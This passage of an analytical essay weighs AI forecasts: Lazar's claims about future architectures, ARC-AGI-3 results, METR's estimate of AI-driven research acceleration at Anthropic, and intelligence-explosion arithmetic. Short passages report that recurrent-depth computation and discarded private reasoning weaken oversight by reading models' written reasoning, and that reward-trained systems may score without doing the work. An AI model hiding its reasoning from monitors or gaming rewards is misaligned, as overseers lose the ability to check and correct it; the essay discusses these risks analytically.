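Lazar's argument is weakest where it moves from "within a decade" to "similar". Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, in 2017, and ChatGPT reached the public five years later. A decade is long enough for another design to go from publication to public use. Lazar could reply that a rival would now have to beat an architecture that thousands of engineers have spent years refining. That makes it likely, though not certain, that transformative AI will use a similar design. Fisher and Severini, citing Bostrom,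 note that even someone who understands current AI in detail can't be certain what artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, will be like. Lazar can accept this, because his argument only requires a good guess.

### What has to be similar

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue a news story for a few paragraphs before becoming incoherent. R1 has 671 billion and solves competition mathematics problems. Both are transformers that produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so an engineer who understood GPT-2 in 2019 would have recognized most of R1's design. She could have predicted that GPT-2's successors would repeat the prejudices in their training text and state falsehoods fluently, because both behaviors come from imitating what people write. But she could not have inferred from the design that they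 would work through hard problems at length.

Two systems are therefore "relevantly similar" for a given projection if they share the features it relies on. Lazar's worry about platform companies relies only on agents extending the reach of whoever directs them, so it would still apply after almost any change of architecture. A plan to oversee AI by reading its reasoning is more vulnerable to such changes, because it relies on that reasoning being readable.

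A language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces the next token. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that models get around this limit by writing down intermediate results and reading them back, as a person does with a long sum. People can also read these notes, and AI companies monitor them for signs that an agent is doing something it shouldn't. In September 2026 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra used "recurrent depth", which passes information through the same layers several times before the model writes anything. Fortune (2026) pointed out that part of the reasoning then never appears in ordinary language.

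OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, objected that the company had limited the technique. According to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a Chinese article on the dispute, he said the computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is less than twice as deep as in GPT-4. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka adds that making an ordinary model larger also hides more of its computation.

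If they are right, the architecture has hardly changed. But Pachocki also wrote, in a post that Reece (2026) quotes in *Astra*, that monitoring written reasoning is "fragile" and getting worse, for reasons that don't depend on architecture. A future system could therefore easily pass Lazar's test on architecture even if one of the main ways of overseeing today's systems no longer works on it.

### Two limits that fell

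Before reasoning models arrived in late 2024, Lazar thought one could plausibly argue that language models had a built-in ceiling. They used the same amount of computation for every token, so choosing a word that a whole argument depended on took no more computation than choosing between "a" and "the". They also based each new token on what they had already written, so a model that had made a mistake tended to build on it instead of going back to correct it.

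Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, put a similar argument into mathematical form in 2023. Suppose a model has a chance *e* of going irretrievably wrong at each token. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens is right is then

(1 − *e*)^*n*.

If *e* is 0.1 percent, a 1,000-token answer is right 37 percent of the time, and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000 tries.

Reasoning models often write more than 10,000 tokens on a hard problem, which improves their answers. Developers trained them with reinforcement learning to write out their work, check it and backtrack when it fails. A model that writes 10,000 tokens before answering yes or no uses roughly 10,000 times as much computation as one that answers immediately, and it can reserve that extra computation for difficult questions. It still makes errors, but it can recover from many of them, so LeCun's formula no longer describes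 it.

These models are still transformers that spend about the same computation on each token. The claims about limits correctly described how a model produces one token but were wrong about what it could do with thousands. A component's limit constrains the whole system only if there is no way around that component, which is much harder to show. Other supposed limits may still be real, and people tend to remember the ones that were overcome. Lazar himself doesn't expect unlimited returns from longer reasoning.

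The example supports Lazar's view that the architecture will last, but it counts against his view that understanding the architecture helps people foresee what it will do. An expert on transformers in 2022 had better reasons than most people to expect a ceiling, but would have been proved wrong within about two years. ARC Prize (2025), which runs a series of reasoning tests, considers reasoning systems a new technology "on par with the invention of LLMs", while Lazar treats them as close relatives of GPT-2. ARC Prize is looking mostly at what the systems can do, and Lazar at how they are built.

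### The case for a break

Many researchers doubt that current approaches will be enough. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field. Van der Weij notes that 67 percent of them were academics and 19 percent worked in companies. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76 percent thought that scaling current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. About 60 percent thought that human-like reasoning would need at least half of the methods to be symbolic, meaning that they manipulate explicit rules, as an ordinary computer program does.

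The survey is weaker evidence for a break than it looks. Reasoning models were only just arriving when the panel behind it was working, from summer 2024 to spring 2025 (AIhub, *Report on the future of AI research*, 2025). The survey question was also about scaling. Someone in 2019 who doubted that scaling alone would turn GPT-2 into R1 would have been right, because R1 also needed a new kind of training. Yet Lazar uses R1 as an example of continuity, so a respondent could doubt that scaling is enough and still answer yes to his question.

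François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, thinks that the push for larger models blurred the difference between memorized skills and general intelligence, which is the ability to handle problems one has never seen. The Decoder reports that on the visual puzzles he published in 2019, the very large GPT-4.5 scored only about 10 percent, while people consistently score above 95. When OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 percent in December 2024, Chollet called it a surprising step and wrote that "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

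Chollet credits the progress to systems that adapt while solving a problem, not to scale alone, and he expects future AI to combine deep learning with symbolic reasoning. In a conference talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet 2025), he said that pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization."

LeCun wants a more thorough change. He argues that predicting words can't give a machine a good enough model of how the world works, and in late 2025 he announced he was leaving Meta to start a company that builds "world models". These are meant to predict how an action will change a situation, and to use the predictions for planning. If TAI requires such models, developers will have to train it differently and on different data, and much of what people know about language models won't apply.

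### Learning unfamiliar games

In March 2026 ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a test that bears on both men's arguments. *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes it as hundreds of simple turn-based games with no instructions, rules or stated goals. The player has to find out how each game works and what counts as winning. By Lazar's account, an AI in mid-2022 could beat anyone at go, but it had to play a new game against itself millions of times to learn it, and it failed if someone changed the rules slightly.

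The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people, so solving every game isn't enough for 100 percent. People can solve all of the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 percent on the public ones. AI scores rose very quickly:

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best at launch | 0.26% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
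| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| By early December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Elektrine's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3*, a repost of the announcement, gives the launch figure, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the scores for GPT-6.2 Astra. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's blog post *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called 7.8 percent "scandalous", an objection that lasted about two months.

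ARC Prize had also expected an AI to need many more actions than a person even when it solved a game. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in the adapted setup, Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96 percent of levels. It kept notes on the rules and object positions in a shorthand it had made up. In another setup, which let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened.

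Astra adapts as it plays and builds symbolic models, much as Chollet said AI would have to, but it uses a language model to build them. The AAAI respondents who thought symbolic methods essential may therefore be right even if the architecture doesn't change, since a transformer that writes and runs programs uses both neural and symbolic methods. Astra's results are harder to reconcile with a strong version of LeCun's view, because it built working models of unfamiliar worlds and planned with them. But those worlds were tiny, and the same action always had the same effect. ARC Prize doesn't call Astra AGI, partly for this reason.

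### What is still missing

Lazar's later slides list memory and creativity as the main remaining defects of AI agents. Critics add learning on the job to the list. Robots also still lack most human physical skills.

The ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest that memory within a task depends largely on the software around the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The setup also dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. When OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced a sixth as much output. The change also makes oversight harder, because the model carries forward reasoning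 that ARC Prize's staff can't see instead of notes that people can read.

Learning on the job is harder to judge. When Nvidia's chief executive responded to OpenAI's Astra by declaring that AGI had arrived, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered with ten criteria that he thinks current AI doesn't fully meet, including continual learning, according to the Taiwanese news report *黃仁勳祝賀OpenAI推出Astra 直言「AGI已經到來」* (ETtoday, 2026). An agent can get surprisingly far without the obvious method of continual learning, which is to let a model change its own weights as it works. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that never trains on the games it is playing. Instead, it tries a few actions at a time and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts. It scored 75.56 percent on the contest's public leaderboard.

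These games are short, however. ARC Prize's human testers attempted about nine in a 90-minute session, or one every ten minutes. Good notes may be enough for ten minutes of learning. Someone who has run a factory for ten years knows a great deal that she couldn't write down, and the games don't show whether an AI could learn that from its own files.

The evidence on creativity is the most confusing. AI has solved problems that defeated mathematicians for generations, which would count as creative if a person had done it. According to Faisal, ARC Prize's organizers think AI did this by working exhaustively through problems that people had already formalized. They plan to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test what they call the "invention gap", the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, which also suggests that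 something is missing.

Lazar similarly thinks AI can already make progress within an existing scientific paradigm but can't yet produce a new one. This claim is hard to refute, because after each success a critic can say that the problem needed only known ideas. A test published in advance would make the claim easier to check. Producing a new paradigm is also a very high standard, since few human scientists ever do it, and an AI could do most people's jobs without doing so.

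These results involve little physical skill, because the games take place on a screen. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, but no robot can do the range of things a plumber or nurse does in a day. Lazar treats robotics as a separate path and mostly leaves it out, because he thinks runaway progress in software would be enough to justify his concerns. It might be, but his definition requires change in nearly every sector. Farming, building and nursing would probably change more slowly if AI could only instruct the people doing the work.

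### Lazar's later ordering

In the 2025 essay, Lazar gave one answer for all of TAI, whether it took the form of autonomous agents or of AI that accelerates science. His slides sort AI's prospects by how near they are:

- Agents are "locked in", and he thinks that improving them takes only good practice environments and reward signals for reinforcement learning.
- AI for science is "on the horizon", with mathematics as the early sign and creativity as the bottleneck.
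- Independent superintelligence, which would act on its own and surpass people, is something he "can't rule out".

Lazar has become more confident about agents. One of his examples of TAI in 2025 was an agent that reliably fills whole roles, and in the slides he now calls AGI, judged by what it can do, "very close". An ethicist who took up his project in 2025 could now study some of what she had been trying to anticipate.

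He has become less confident about architecture, at least for the most extreme case. In the essay, he expected TAI in general to resemble current systems. The slides describe independent superintelligence as "plausibly beyond current architectures", though he warns against betting on that. So his answer to his first question is now a firm yes for agents, a fairly confident yes for much of AI science, and a maybe for superintelligence. Separate answers are better than a single one because the evidence differs so much between the three. Superintelligence has the highest stakes but is also the closest to the limit of what can be foreseen, and he suspects that few major obstacles separate it from AI that does science.

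### What would carry over

Lazar's most important reason for acting now is that today's leading companies will probably develop TAI, so people who influence those companies can influence TAI. This reason doesn't depend much on architecture, because a company with money, researchers and data centers can adopt a new design. But his own comparison of GPT-2 with R1 is a reason for caution, because the developers changed more than the architecture did. OpenAI built GPT-2 in 2019, while R1 came from DeepSeek, which was founded in 2023.

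Knowledge about hardware would probably still apply after a moderate break. Even a world model like LeCun's would be a large neural network, and its developers would most likely train it on the same sort of chips. A government that tracks large chip purchases could keep doing so, unless someone found a design that needed far less computing power. Tracking would be much less useful for controlling who runs a model after training. Frieder's agent played its games offline on a single graphics card, nine months after the best models had scored under 1 percent on the same kind of test.

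Training methods also look fairly durable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model's abilities to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, the same broad methods developers used for its predecessors. If developers reward a system for high scores, it may learn to get them without doing the work, whatever its architecture. Research on that problem should therefore remain useful as long as developers use rewards.

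Detailed knowledge of what AI can't do goes out of date much sooner, as the July scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. A safeguard that depends on agents forgetting what they did an hour ago could fail when a developer changes a setting. Knowledge of how to read a model's reasoning may not last either. A law that requires inspectors to read that reasoning would need changing if models stopped writing it down, while one that gives inspectors the right to test a model before its release could apply to almost any kind of machine.

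## Does AI-assisted AI research make the future harder to foresee?

People did nearly all the research behind the trends that forecasters extend. AI now does a growing share of AI research, so how fast AI improves depends partly on how good it already is. Forecasters disagree about how strong that dependence is, and fairly small changes in its strength can move the expected date of TAI by years.

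### The research feedback loop

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design better machines. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes the passage and considers the modern version of the idea, recursive self-improvement, just as speculative.

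Good imagined a machine better than anyone at everything. A weaker version of the loop can start much earlier, with an AI that only saves researchers some time:

1. Researchers use AI to write code, run experiments and help choose which experiments to run.
2. They find improvements sooner, such as a training method that gets the same result from half the computing power.
3. The next model is more capable, so it saves researchers more time, and the cycle repeats.

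Experiments hold the loop back, because researchers have to test their ideas and the tests use computing power. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, the speed of software progress is proportional to

*L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45,

where *L* is research labor, human or AI, and *C* is the computing power available for experiments. Ten times as much labor with the same computing power gives only about 3.5 times as much progress.

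Diminishing returns also hold the loop back, since researchers use up the easy ideas first. Suppose each doubling of AI's abilities takes twice as much research as the one before. If a doubling also makes research three times as fast, the next one takes two-thirds as long, and progress speeds up. If it makes research only 1.5 times as fast, the next one takes a third longer, and progress slows unless companies add people and chips.

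The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the automation of AI research into three stages. AI first automates coding. It then improves its "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, until it matches the best human researcher. The project calls AI at this level a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), and a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In the last stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. The outcome depends largely on whether research taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find. In some of the project's simulations, AI goes from SAR to superintelligence within months, while in others the acceleration ends and further progress has to wait for more chips.

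### METR inside Anthropic

Until recently, outsiders had little evidence about the loop except what AI companies and their staff reported. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

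The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its rivals do. METR's overall estimate, which applies only to well-specified tasks, was about double the earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

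METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably helped when the acceleration began in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

Readers can't check the guess about AI's share. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said it was withholding information that could help other AI developers. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That would be very useful to know, but Anthropic redacted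 the analysis of the bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz points out.

People inside the company can therefore see further ahead than people outside it. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that the speed-up from AI was considerable but less than twofold. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version of that report called it plausible that the speed-up was more than twofold, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators. Mowshowitz adds that the scores of unreleased models rule out a view that someone could argue for from Anthropic's public models alone, that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

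Even with inside access, it was hard to tell when Anthropic had reached a danger level it had defined beforehand. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### How much faster are the researchers?

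If AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) estimates the researchers' speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better software. Suppose software used to supply two-thirds of it. If training runs keep growing at the old rate, software has to supply five-thirds of the old total for overall progress to double, which is 2.5 times as much as before. Cotra allows a range of two to three times. She then assumes that labor and experimental computing power matter equally, so software progress grows with the square root of labor. To speed up software two or three times, labor has to become four to nine times as productive. Months of faster progress also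 use up ideas sooner, so sustaining the speed-up takes a still larger gain, and she settles on about tenfold.

A tenfold gain of this kind is worth more than a staff ten times as large, because ten people seldom get ten times as much done as one. Cotra compares it to giving every researcher ten days to work for each day that passes outside. In informal Slack polls that Anthropic's staff answered with emoji, the reported speed-up reached 12 times in October.

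Karthik Tadepalli at first used figures like these to defend METR's estimate, then changed his mind. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli 2026) argues that if AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer firing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its best models. The 98 percent figure fits the assumption that output grows with the square root of headcount. Multiplying output by seven would then take 49 times as many researchers, so one researcher in 49 with AI could match the whole staff without it. By the same reasoning, Anthropic should prefer losing 91 percent of its experimental computing power to losing the models. Tadepalli suspects that its researchers would reject both trades.

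OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median respondent would have given up 40 percent of the team's headcount, or 30 percent of its computing power, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that both answers imply a speed-up of about 1.3 times, which would make overall progress only 10 to 12 percent faster. He expects the true effect to be larger, but not enormously larger.

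This is a good reason to distrust the figure of 12, but it doesn't show that 1.3 is right. GPT-5.2 was already a useful assistant, so OpenAI's question measured what newer models add, not AI's total contribution. The respondents also worked at a different company.

Researchers have only just begun to measure directly how much AI speeds up AI research. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight working hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 reached the others' eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because both groups had AI, the speed-up over working without it could be considerably larger. But this was a pilot on one task with an easily measured result, and most research results are harder to measure.

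Self-reports are distrusted for good reason. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey, objected to its sample size and framing, and noted that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises even more basic questions about another Anthropic survey, including how long people spent answering it.

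If the researchers didn't speed up tenfold, something else has to explain METR's figures. The acceleration may be smaller than METR thinks, or Anthropic may have given its researchers much more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out training runs as an explanation, but not experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that an increase in experimental computing power is almost certain, since a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to let them test more ideas. He calculates that experimental computing power at twice its trend level would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, and concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once the extra computing power is counted.

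If Anthropic added the chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI still seems to have caused the acceleration. But for forecasting, it matters whether a speed-up relies on more chips or better AI. One that relies on chips should level off sooner, because a company can't keep doubling its experimental computing power every few months when it has to buy the chips or take them away from training and customers. It would also be easier for outsiders to anticipate, since they can track chip purchases better than researchers' productivity.

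### Later, then earlier again

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates several times since it published its scenario, and a major reason has been its changing estimates of how much AI speeds up research. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) treated 2027 as the most likely year for AGI, with median dates somewhat later. The table below lists milestones from easiest to hardest. An automated coder can replace a company's whole programming staff, and a superhuman coder is the project's earlier version of nearly the same milestone.

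| Published | Milestone | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Project's model: 2027 to 2028; Lifland: 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: late 2029; Lifland: 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: mid-2028; Lifland: mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | Kokotajlo: around the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | SAR | All the update's authors: likely in 2027 |

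The dates moved later in December 2025 mostly because of changes to the model rather than news. The new version assumed that AI would speed up research less before it automated the work completely, and the model's date for full coding automation became three to five years later. The dates moved earlier in April because Kokotajlo and colleagues had seen faster progress in coding than they expected and a rapid increase in the use of coding agents.

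Then METR published its assessment. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from it that AI is making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. A simple way to get roughly that number is to credit AI with 80 percent of the extra speed:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7.

In August, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. The project had revised this quantity downward eleven months earlier, but it was now much higher than forecast. Lifland and colleagues now expect SAR in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

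They support these dates with several methods. Extending the recent improvement in research taste gives SAR in July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027, and extending the self-reported speed-ups gives mid-2028. Among the runs of their full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, the median is February 2027. The agreement between these results is less reassuring than it looks, because most of the methods draw on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic reports about itself. If those sources overstate AI's contribution, several of the dates will be too early.

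A result that a forecaster considered very unlikely is also a reason to doubt the measurement. Suppose you gave a 4 percent chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more. Suppose, too, that METR would produce an estimate like this 70 percent of the time if the speed-up were that large, and 10 percent of the time if it were smaller. Your probability should then rise to

(0.04 × 0.7) / (0.04 × 0.7 + 0.96 × 0.1) ≈ 23 percent.

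That is a large change, but the speed-up would still be less likely than not. To put its probability above 50 percent, you would have to think METR would make this mistake less than 3 percent of the time, but METR itself would not be surprised if the whole acceleration were only 1.3.

Lifland and colleagues could discount the 4 percent by answering that their model was wrong in August, and they list several reasons it might have been. But then the model also deserves less trust when they use it to turn the new estimate into a date. Mowshowitz takes a position in between in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below half, and thinks that many people are now making changes they should have made months ago. Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's assessment.

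### From AI research to other work

Most forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume that an AI that can take over AI research would soon be able to do almost everything else. Tadepalli points out that METR's assessment contains no evidence about this step. People who expect TAI to take decades often accept that AI will automate AI research but doubt that it will then be easy to collect the data an AI needs to learn other kinds of work, and nothing that happened at Anthropic should change their minds.

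The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, defends the step in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel 2026). He agrees that current AI is worse than people at almost everything. But he argues that AI could become very good at AI research while remaining bad at other jobs, because a computer can check the results, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how fast it masters a new video game. The discoveries it made would then carry over to other tasks, as earlier ones have. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it turned out to work for images and much else. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming. Patel imagines AI systems that do this research making as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6.

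He also has an answer about data. A study he helped pay for found that better data explains more of the improvement in pretraining since 2019 than better architectures do. The better data came mainly from improved ways of filtering text and generating it artificially, which is work for AI researchers, not for experts in other fields. This answers the objection fairly well for text, but less well for knowledge that nobody has written down, because there is nothing to filter.

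Cindy Wu, another of Patel's critics, argues that most of the difficulty lies in turning a vague aim into a measure that an AI can improve on without gaming it. Patel's measures may be good enough for general ability, but how to measure good nursing or fair judging is less obvious.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts an earlier step in the argument, that delegating tasks to AI leads to faster progress. He recalls that a year ago, many people expected software output to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point, but they release software only moderately faster. He expects AI to take over the work people understand well enough to specify as tasks, while people keep the essential work between those tasks, which is hard to specify.

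The arithmetic shows how much that remaining work matters. If AI makes 80 percent of a project ten times as fast and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole project becomes

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) ≈ 3.6

times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would only make it five times as fast. This may also help explain the Slack polls, since someone could honestly report a twelvefold speed-up on the part of the job that AI had just done. Kokotajlo would answer that the share left to people won't stay at 20 percent, and the dispute is mostly about how fast it will shrink.

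### Would the loop sustain itself?

Before METR published its findings, Ramez Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He still expected AI to improve extremely fast compared with other technologies, because companies keep adding resources. He acknowledged that he might be wrong, as earlier forecasters who underestimated AI had been.

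A simplified version of the loop shows what such an estimate means. Suppose people and chips alone would produce 10 units of progress a year, and each unit helps researchers find another 0.2. The 10 units lead to 2 more, those 2 lead to 0.4, and so on. If *r* is the amount that each unit adds, the speed-up is

1 / (1 − *r*),

which is 1.25 when *r* is 0.2. A loop that sustained itself would need an *r* of 1, so this one is five times too weak. At a tenth of the required strength, the speed-up is about 1.11.

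By the same formula, the speed-up of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues infer corresponds to an *r* of about 0.4. That is at least twice as strong as Naam's estimate suggests, but less than half of what a self-sustaining loop would need. This calculation is crude because it assumes the loop has reached a steady state and its strength is fixed. If AI is taking over more of the research every month, *r* is rising, and last year's average is a poor guide to next year's value. The speed-up also becomes very sensitive to *r* as *r* approaches 1. Raising *r* from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the speed-up by only about 14%, while raising it from 0.85 to 0.95 triples it. Forecasts would therefore be least reliable when the loop is close to sustaining itself.

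Competition between companies offers some indirect evidence of how strong the loop is. If it were already strong, the companies with the best internal models should be pulling away from the rest. Tadepalli had dismissed Google DeepMind as a contender, but he observes that it has caught up on public tests, even though its research automation looks more like OpenAI's than like METR's picture of Anthropic. He concedes that there may still be a gap between the companies' internal models.

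Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Kokotajlo discussed the question on Patel's podcast in November. According to Patel's summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent. They disagree mainly about whether better software could sustain the loop of AI improving AI with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident that the loop would continue through many factors of ten before fizzling out. Kokotajlo thinks AI research will more likely than not become fully automated in 2027, and that weaknesses such as AI's need for enormous amounts of data would then disappear fairly quickly.

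The two men agree that the difference between their probabilities isn't huge. A 20 percent chance means odds of 1 to 4, so evidence four times as likely if Kokotajlo is right than if he is wrong would bring Erdil to even odds. But Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Someone who shares his view has to take seriously both an explosion within about two years and a wait of fourteen years or more, and a compromise date such as 2033 would be a poor guide to either.

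### The same distance in less time

Since Lazar's horizon is a matter of change rather than dates, the number of years it covers depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose people can reasonably understand AI that is five years of progress away, measured at the old rate. If progress is twice as fast, they reach that point in 2.5 years. If the speed starts at double and doubles again each year, they reach it after *T* years, where

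(2 / ln 2) × (2^*T* − 1) = 5,

which gives a *T* of about 1.5. The next five years' worth of progress would then take less than nine months. People could understand future AI exactly as well as before and still see a much shorter way ahead on the calendar.

The range of possible futures also widens. If AI progress stays at twice the old rate for three years, it produces what would have taken six years before. If it starts at twice the old rate and then doubles in speed every two years, it produces about 10.5 years' worth, and if it doubles every year, about 20. METR's comparison covers only one year of faster progress at one company, which is too little to distinguish these cases.

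Faster research doesn't by itself make TAI less like current systems. If TAI requires a certain amount of further progress, acceleration brings it sooner without adding to that amount, so Lazar's comparison with GPT-2 and R1 could still hold. But if research doubles in speed, his "decade" would contain twenty years of progress at the old rate, so a system that arrives near the end of it could be much less familiar than he expected.

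Faster AI research may even make the other half of Lazar's horizon, the surrounding society, easier to foresee. Elections, court cases and school years would still take as long as they do now, and a country usually changes less in eighteen months than in five years. If AI research speeds up and most other things don't, TAI could arrive in a world that people still recognize, though they would have had less time to prepare for it.

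## Will society look much as it does now when transformative AI arrives?

Lazar's conditional projections work only if society is still roughly as it is now when TAI arrives. He defends this assumption in a single sentence of the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, where he calls the world's social structures "comparatively stable, at least at the macro-level" despite the turmoil of early 2025.

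His assumption is easier to defend because it covers society only "at the macro-level". A rich democracy will probably still have courts, taxes, a currency and a few very large companies in ten years, even if it has changed its government twice. His worry about platform companies requires little more than that. But much bigger changes sometimes happen within a decade. A Soviet planner who made the same assumption in 1985 would have been badly wrong by the end of 1991.

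Lazar sounds much less sure in his later slides. He describes liberal democratic institutions as "sliding into a basin of mutually reinforcing crises" and thinks that AI-enabled authoritarianism might dominate the world by the end of the 2030s. This doesn't directly contradict the essay, because an institution can decline for years and still be recognizable. But such a decline would weaken projections that rely on institutions working well rather than merely existing, such as the projection that judges would stop a government from misusing AI surveillance. The worry about platform companies would still hold, since weaker governments would restrain those companies less.

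One remedy is to make the projection for more than one society and average the results. Suppose a harm has a 10 percent chance if institutions stay about as strong as they are now and a 50 percent chance if they weaken badly, and that there is a 30 percent chance of their weakening. The overall chance is then

0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 50% = 22%,

which is more than double the figure for today's society alone.

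Lazar asks about society when TAI arrives. Society can't look the same some years later, because he defines TAI as AI that changes nearly every part of it. How long people have between TAI's arrival and those changes depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology from invention into everyday use.

### AI as normal technology

In April 2025 Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both of Princeton University, argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI would take decades to transform the economy and society. The title makes their argument sound more sceptical than it is, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) puts AI on the scale of the industrial revolution. They therefore expect transformative AI by Karnofsky's definition, but not by Lazar's, which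 requires the change to be rapid.

They argue that a new AI method affects society only after passing through several stages, each of which has its own speed limits. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, lays the stages out roughly like this:

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
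| Innovation, or making products | AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps people | Models can do a task but not reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn; safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalization of software | Economic indicators | Organizations, laws and norms have to change |

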